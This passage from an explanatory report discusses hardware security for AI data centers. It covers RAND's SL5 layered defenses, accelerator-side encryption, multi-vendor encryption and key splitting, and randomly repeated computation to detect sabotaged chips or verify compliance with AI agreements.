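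Specialists differ widely on these judgments. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views varied much more on supply chains, physical access and the most capable states. Some thought Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, applied a method from safety engineering to the same problem and found that they needed subject experts to refine the analysis accurately.

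### Designs that expect some parts to be compromised

If inspectors can't find every altered part, an operator can try to build a cluster that stays secure even with a few of them inside. RAND asked for eight independent layers of security at SL5, each of which should hold even if the others fail. If each layer independently had a one-in-three chance of failing, an attacker would get through all eight about once in 6,561 attempts. But one altered chip can break several layers at once if they run on it, so the layers' hardware has to be independent too.

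The SL5 draft applies this idea to the server around the accelerator. Data arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the server from accessing accelerator memory before decrypting them. It encrypts the results before allowing access again. An implant on the BMC or an interposer on the server's memory would capture only ciphertext, and the keys that TEE.fail can extract from the main processor would no longer expose the weights.

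Current chips don't fully work this way. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the main processor's TEE to isolate its memory. A compromised server might also run permitted operations in an order that leaks data, which today's accelerators can't prevent. The accelerator could check the order, or the developer could combine operations into larger units and verify that those units don't leak data. Neither approach protects against a Trojan in the accelerator itself.

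Mixing suppliers helps protect the links between buildings. The SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices in series, from different makers. A malicious outer device receives only data that the inner one has already encrypted. The outer device also encrypts any data that a malicious inner device leaks, although the inner device could still signal slowly by varying the timing of packets. Either device can cut the connection, so this arrangement protects secrecy but makes the links less reliable.

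Operators could protect keys in a similar way. To split a key *k*, they choose a random value *a* of the same length and calculate *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*. Neither *a* nor *b* alone reveals anything about *k*, so operators can store the two in security chips from different makers. The weak point is the chip that combines them for decryption.

Catching wrong results requires a different approach, repeating some of the work on other hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, proposes this for checking compliance with international agreements on AI. The operator commits to a record of its computations before learning which ones inspectors will repeat. The inspectors choose these at random and run them again on several different systems. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version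 of the proposal, assumes that the two sides are hostile states and does not require either to trust the other's chips.

An AI developer could use the same method against sabotage. Repeating 1 percent of training steps would add roughly 1 percent to the computation and, if 100 steps had been altered, would catch at least one about 63 percent of the time. This method only detects errors, so it needs far less computation than King and colleagues' scheme, which also corrects them and requires four chips in place of every one.

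The second system needs chips of a different design, since two copies of the same Trojan could make the same mistake. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a careful attacker could stay within them. A single wrong answer at a critical moment would usually escape a 1 percent check. Weight theft on any scale would too, because a chip can copy weights and still calculate correctly.

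Many of these designs depend on features that chipmakers must include before finalizing a chip, years before a developer can install it. Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5 in 2028 or 2029 and list whether suitable accelerators will be available by then as an open question. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the project that produced the draft, predicts that without extra effort SL5 will probably come only after AI has automated AI research.
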